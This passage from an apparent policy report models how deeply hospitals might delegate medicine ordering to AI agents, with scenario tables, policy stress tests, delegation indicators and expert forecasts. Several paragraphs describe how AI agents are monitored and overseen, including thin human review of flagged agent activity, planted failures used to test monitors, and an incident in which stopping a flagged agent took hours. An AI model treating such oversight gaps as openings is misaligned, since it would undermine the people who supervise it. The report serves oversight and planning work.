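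A transitional arrangement can last a long time. A hospital with a moderately capable agent at level 3 has ten wrong orders a day, and its managers might tolerate them for years if the cost of urgent replacements falls on the wards' budgets. If the hospital's buyers left in the meantime, it could gradually move close to level 4 without making any further decision.

### Conditional judgements

The regulator also wants to know which combinations of capability and depth deserve the most attention. Multiplying separate probabilities for the two would assume that they are independent, which competition makes unlikely. The regulator should instead estimate how much hospitals will let agents do at each level of capability. Finance directors, auditors and insurers are better placed to make that estimate than AI researchers, because they will help decide.

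Suppose they give these answers:

| Capability | Chance of this capability | Levels 0–1 | Levels 2–3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Moderate | 50% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| High | 30% | 25% | 40% | 35% |

The chance of highly capable agents with little authority (levels 0–1) is 0.30 × 0.25, or 7.5 per cent. Levels 0–1 have an overall chance of 56.5 per cent, so assuming that capability and delegation are independent would wrongly raise this figure to about 17 per cent. The same assumption would lower the chance of highly capable agents at level 4 from 10.5 per cent to less than 5 per cent.

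Forecasters already use this format for other questions. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists and several other groups between October 2025 and February 2026. Each participant gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and then forecast economic outcomes under each. The instructions stressed that the three scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use.

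The economists disagreed much more about the effects of AI than about its progress. Disagreement about effects at a given level of progress accounted for 16.1 per cent of the variation in their forecasts of GDP growth for 2030. Disagreement about progress accounted for 0.3 per cent, and the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Experts might disagree about delegation in the same way, though GDP growth is a very different quantity.

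Karger and colleagues point out that two people who imagined rapid progress may have pictured different AI systems, which would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics. The regulator can reduce this problem by defining capability as an error rate on one kind of work.

### Four scenarios

The regulator writes up four of the nine combinations:

- **Signed by hand** (high capability, levels 0–1). Agents get one order in 1,000 wrong, but insurers won't cover an order that no pharmacist has approved. There are too few pharmacists, so some wards run short while correct orders wait for a signature.
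- **Unchecked orders** (moderate capability, levels 2–3). Short of staff, hospitals let agents order without approval. The 200 hospitals together send about 2,000 wrong orders a day, but nobody adds them up. The former buyers do other jobs in the hospitals and could return.
- **No buyers left** (moderate capability, level 4). The buyers have gone, and only the agents' supplier can read the ordering records. Hospitals know how many mistakes the agents make. When the supplier doubles its price, they pay.
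- **Full handover** (high capability, level 4). Agents buy from suppliers' agents and do it better than people ever did. Nearly all the hospitals use one of two models. One morning a fault in one model stops 90 hospitals from ordering.

The regulator leaves out the low-capability combinations because it doubts that agents will still be so unreliable in 2032. It leaves out moderate capability with human approval because that is close to how agents are used now, and its existing plans cover it. It also leaves out highly capable agents at levels 2–3 with buyers who stay in practice. One of the policies it wants to test aims to produce that future, so including that future would assume that the policy had worked.

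### Testing two policies

The first policy is a capability licence, which a developer must get before releasing any model that scores above a threshold in general tests. The government examines the model for dangerous behaviour. In this example, the highly capable agents use models above the threshold and the moderately capable ones don't. The second policy is a fallback duty, under which every hospital must prove it can order essential medicines without AI by doing so for two days a year.

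*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) recommends comparing government responses across scenarios with coarse questions about whether a response applies, whether officials could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. The paper then rates each response's effectiveness and any harm to others on three-point scales. It doesn't weight scenarios by probability, partly because preparing for the most likely threat can go badly wrong. Pandemic influenza, for example, topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

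A simplified version of their test gives these results:

| Scenario | Capability licence | Fallback duty |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by hand | Applies, but doesn't shorten the wait for signatures. | Easy to meet, but adds little. |
| Unchecked orders | Doesn't apply. | Preserves the ability to recover, but doesn't reveal the mistakes. |
| No buyers left | Doesn't apply. | Hospitals can't comply in time. |
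| Full handover | May stop a dangerous model, but doesn't limit dependence on it. | Hospitals pass one at a time, but fail together. |

The licence fails in *Unchecked orders* and *No buyers left* because the harm comes from the authority that hospitals give to unremarkable models. Lowering the threshold would cover those models, but it would also cover them in every pharmacy that only uses them to draft emails. A rule based on an agent's authority would work better. For example, hospitals could be required to report any agent that orders medicines without approval, whichever model it uses.

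The fallback duty fails in *No buyers left* because it comes too late. Suppose each of the 200 hospitals needs ten buyers and has two. Together they must train 1,600 people, which takes two years if each of the 400 remaining buyers can train two people a year. Had the regulator introduced the duty during *Unchecked orders*, when it seemed least necessary, hospitals could have complied more easily by moving staff back to their old jobs.

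In *Full handover*, the annual test misses the case where many hospitals order by hand at once. Testing each of 200 hospitals for two days takes 400 hospital-days. Spread over 250 working days, that means only one or two hospitals order by hand at any time, which suppliers can easily handle. They can't handle 90 hospitals calling on the same morning. The regulator should sometimes test many hospitals at once, along with their suppliers.

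These results also depend on which scenarios the regulator chose. Half of the scenarios involve models below the licence's threshold, which makes the licence look less effective. A planner worried about AI that could help design a pathogen would choose futures in which the licence mattered more and a fallback for ordering medicines hardly mattered. Mengesha and colleagues describe a real case in which 12 of 15 planning scenarios used by the American emergency agency FEMA involved terrorism, which skewed its list of the capabilities the country needed.

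### Testing existing rules

The same approach can show where an organisation's current rules stop working. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) examines five universities in Western Australia using scenarios in which an activity stays recognisably the same while AI gains more authority over it. In one series, AI privately helps a student in a lecture, then attends on the student's behalf, and finally represents the student in an appeal.

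Poudyal calls the three steps augmentation, delegation and autonomous substitution. In augmentation, a person keeps substantive control. In delegation, AI does a limited task while a person sets the goals and reviews the results. In autonomous substitution, AI has standing authority or acts across several settings with little review. Poudyal applied five series of three scenarios to five universities, which gave 75 cases.

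For each case, the study searched the universities' public documents, 133 in all, for a complete route to a decision. A complete route needed someone with the power to decide, criteria, a usable procedure, safeguards and a way to seek a review. A serious gap in any one of these counted as a failure. The universities had a complete route in 16 of 25 augmentation cases, 4 of 25 delegation cases and none of the 25 substitution cases.

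The universities' documents always named someone who might be responsible, but in 50 of the 75 cases they gave that person too little guidance on how to decide. All four successes at the delegation step concerned assessed work, where existing rules on students' assignments could also cover AI.

Poudyal scored every case alone and used only public documents, so the study doesn't show what staff would do in practice. The steps also change the activity as well as the authority. Speaking for a student in an appeal is different from helping in a lecture, so the rules may have failed partly because the activity was new. The health regulator could run a better-controlled test, since ordering medicines is the same activity at every level. The regulator would check whether each hospital's rules name someone who is responsible for an order that nobody approved, and someone who can suspend the agent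 at night.

### Indicators

The regulator also needs to recognize which scenario is developing. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting triggers for revising a plan, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The table lists comparable indicators for delegation.

| Indicator | Sign of deeper delegation | Public data in late 2026 |
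|---|---|---|
| Actions without approval | People approve a smaller share of orders. | Some, from AI companies and surveys |
| Override rate | Reviewers stop fewer deliberately planted mistakes. | Experiments, but little from real workplaces |
| Irreversible actions | Agents make more commitments that nobody can cancel. | An estimate from Anthropic |
| Time to resume by hand | Staff take longer to restore the service in a drill. | Very little |
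| Contracts and insurance | Insurers cover unapproved actions, or contracts make it harder to leave a supplier. | Occasional disclosures |

Much of the public data on approval comes from AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects figures they have published voluntarily. Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them.

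Neither figure directly measures depth of delegation. When Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general request, but people supervise it and approve the results. People at the company still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. The 26 per cent could therefore include a lot of work at level 1.

Shares of activity also become less informative as agents produce more. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text), which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read. The share people reviewed would be close to zero under almost any arrangement. The regulator should instead count important decisions, such as orders for medicines with no substitute.

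Surveys cover more organisations, but their results are hard to compare. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Dynatrace in which people verified 69 per cent of agents' decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority that only 2 per cent of financial firms' AI uses were fully autonomous. Dynatrace counted decisions, while the regulators counted uses, and a single use might involve many decisions.

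*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) uses public files in which people on the code-sharing site GitHub configure agents for particular tasks. The files show which parts of each occupation's work people have built agents for. Technical feasibility was necessary for adoption but didn't fully explain where it happened, which is some evidence that capability isn't the only influence on delegation. But GitHub's users are mostly programmers, and a file of instructions for an agent may not show whether anyone approves the result.

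American airport security already tests its screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays. Apollo has used planted failures to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind for the human reviewers behind those monitors. Tests of human reviewers probably overstate their performance, because reviewers pay more attention when they suspect a test.

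Data on how long people take to recover are scarcer. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the agent took another two and a half hours. A hospital that stopped an agent responsible for ordering medicines would still have to order them another way. A sudden rise in problems would make recovery harder. At Anthropic's reported pace of about 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take nearly two years to review, although the company could presumably work faster in an emergency.

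Contract and insurance terms could give the earliest warning of deeper delegation, because an insurer may agree to cover unapproved orders months before hospitals change their settings. These terms are usually confidential, so the regulator may have to require hospitals to report them.

### What experts forecast

Experts have made many more forecasts about capability than about delegation. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, forecasters with strong records, and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an even chance that, by 2030, AI would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80 per cent success. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours,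 and one model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The highlights of that survey include no question about how much authority people will give AI. The highlights of *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from two months later, don't include one either. Its format would suit such a question, because it asked for forecasts under both slow and rapid AI progress. For example, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years under slow progress and 95 under rapid progress. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the question of when a major government will restrict the release of a model, which is relevant to the capability licence.

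The panel has also forecast adoption. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that experts expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, while the public expected 10 per cent. Experts also expected driverless cars to provide 20 per cent of ride-hailing trips, up from 0.27 per cent, while the public expected 12 per cent. The working-hours forecast measures breadth, because AI could have any level of authority during an assisted hour. The forecast for driverless trips comes closer to measuring depth, because the car makes each turn without the passenger's approval.

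The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues were more cautious about working hours. Their median forecast for 2030 was 10.1 per cent, up from an estimated 3.35 per cent in 2024. The forecast was 8.0 per cent under slow AI progress, 12.9 per cent under moderate progress and 24.2 per cent under rapid progress. They evidently expected breadth to depend heavily on capability, but depth might not.

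The most direct forecast of delegation comes from the research firm Gartner. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Gartner expects AI to make 15 per cent of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, but also expects companies to cancel more than 40 per cent of AI agent projects by the end of 2027. The 15 per cent figure is hard to interpret because choosing an email folder and choosing a drug could each count as one decision.

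An older survey, published by the Pew Research Center and Elon University in 2023, asked experts about control more directly. Of the 540 respondents, 56 per cent thought that by 2035 AI systems would not be designed to let people easily control most decisions made with technology. The respondents weren't a random sample, and they answered before ChatGPT came out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes the delegation of key decisions in a separate category of risk, the loss of human agency. Researchers therefore recognise the issue, but these risk ratings don't forecast how much people will delegate.

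A more useful question would specify a function, a level of delegation and a capability. For example, if agents get fewer than one order in 1,000 wrong in 2030, what share of American hospitals' medicine orders will they place without a person's approval?

### What another axis costs

Adding a delegation axis with three depths to five axes with two outcomes each triples the number of combinations, from 32 to 96. The number of pairs of outcomes that planners must check for consistency rises less, from 40 to 70. But if people can reason directly through only four to six axes, delegation may have to replace another one that matters just as much, such as geopolitics.

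Adding delegation as an axis also makes stress tests larger. Mengesha and colleagues planned eight scenarios for each of four classes of threat and listed 65 possible government responses. Rating every response against all 32 scenarios would take 2,080 assessments. Their small team had time for only 13 of the responses, and no more than two people rated each one. Testing every scenario at three depths of delegation would triple the work, so planners should do this only where the agents' authority could change the result.

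Measuring depth of delegation also takes time. An evaluator can test a model's capability once and publish a result that every hospital can use. To measure depth, the regulator has to visit the hospitals, and its findings can go out of date when a manager changes a setting. Checking 100 orders at each of 30 hospitals, at ten minutes per order, would take one auditor 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

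The three broad depths at least keep the audit simple. For each order, auditors need to know whether a person really approved it and whether the hospital could have placed it without the agent.
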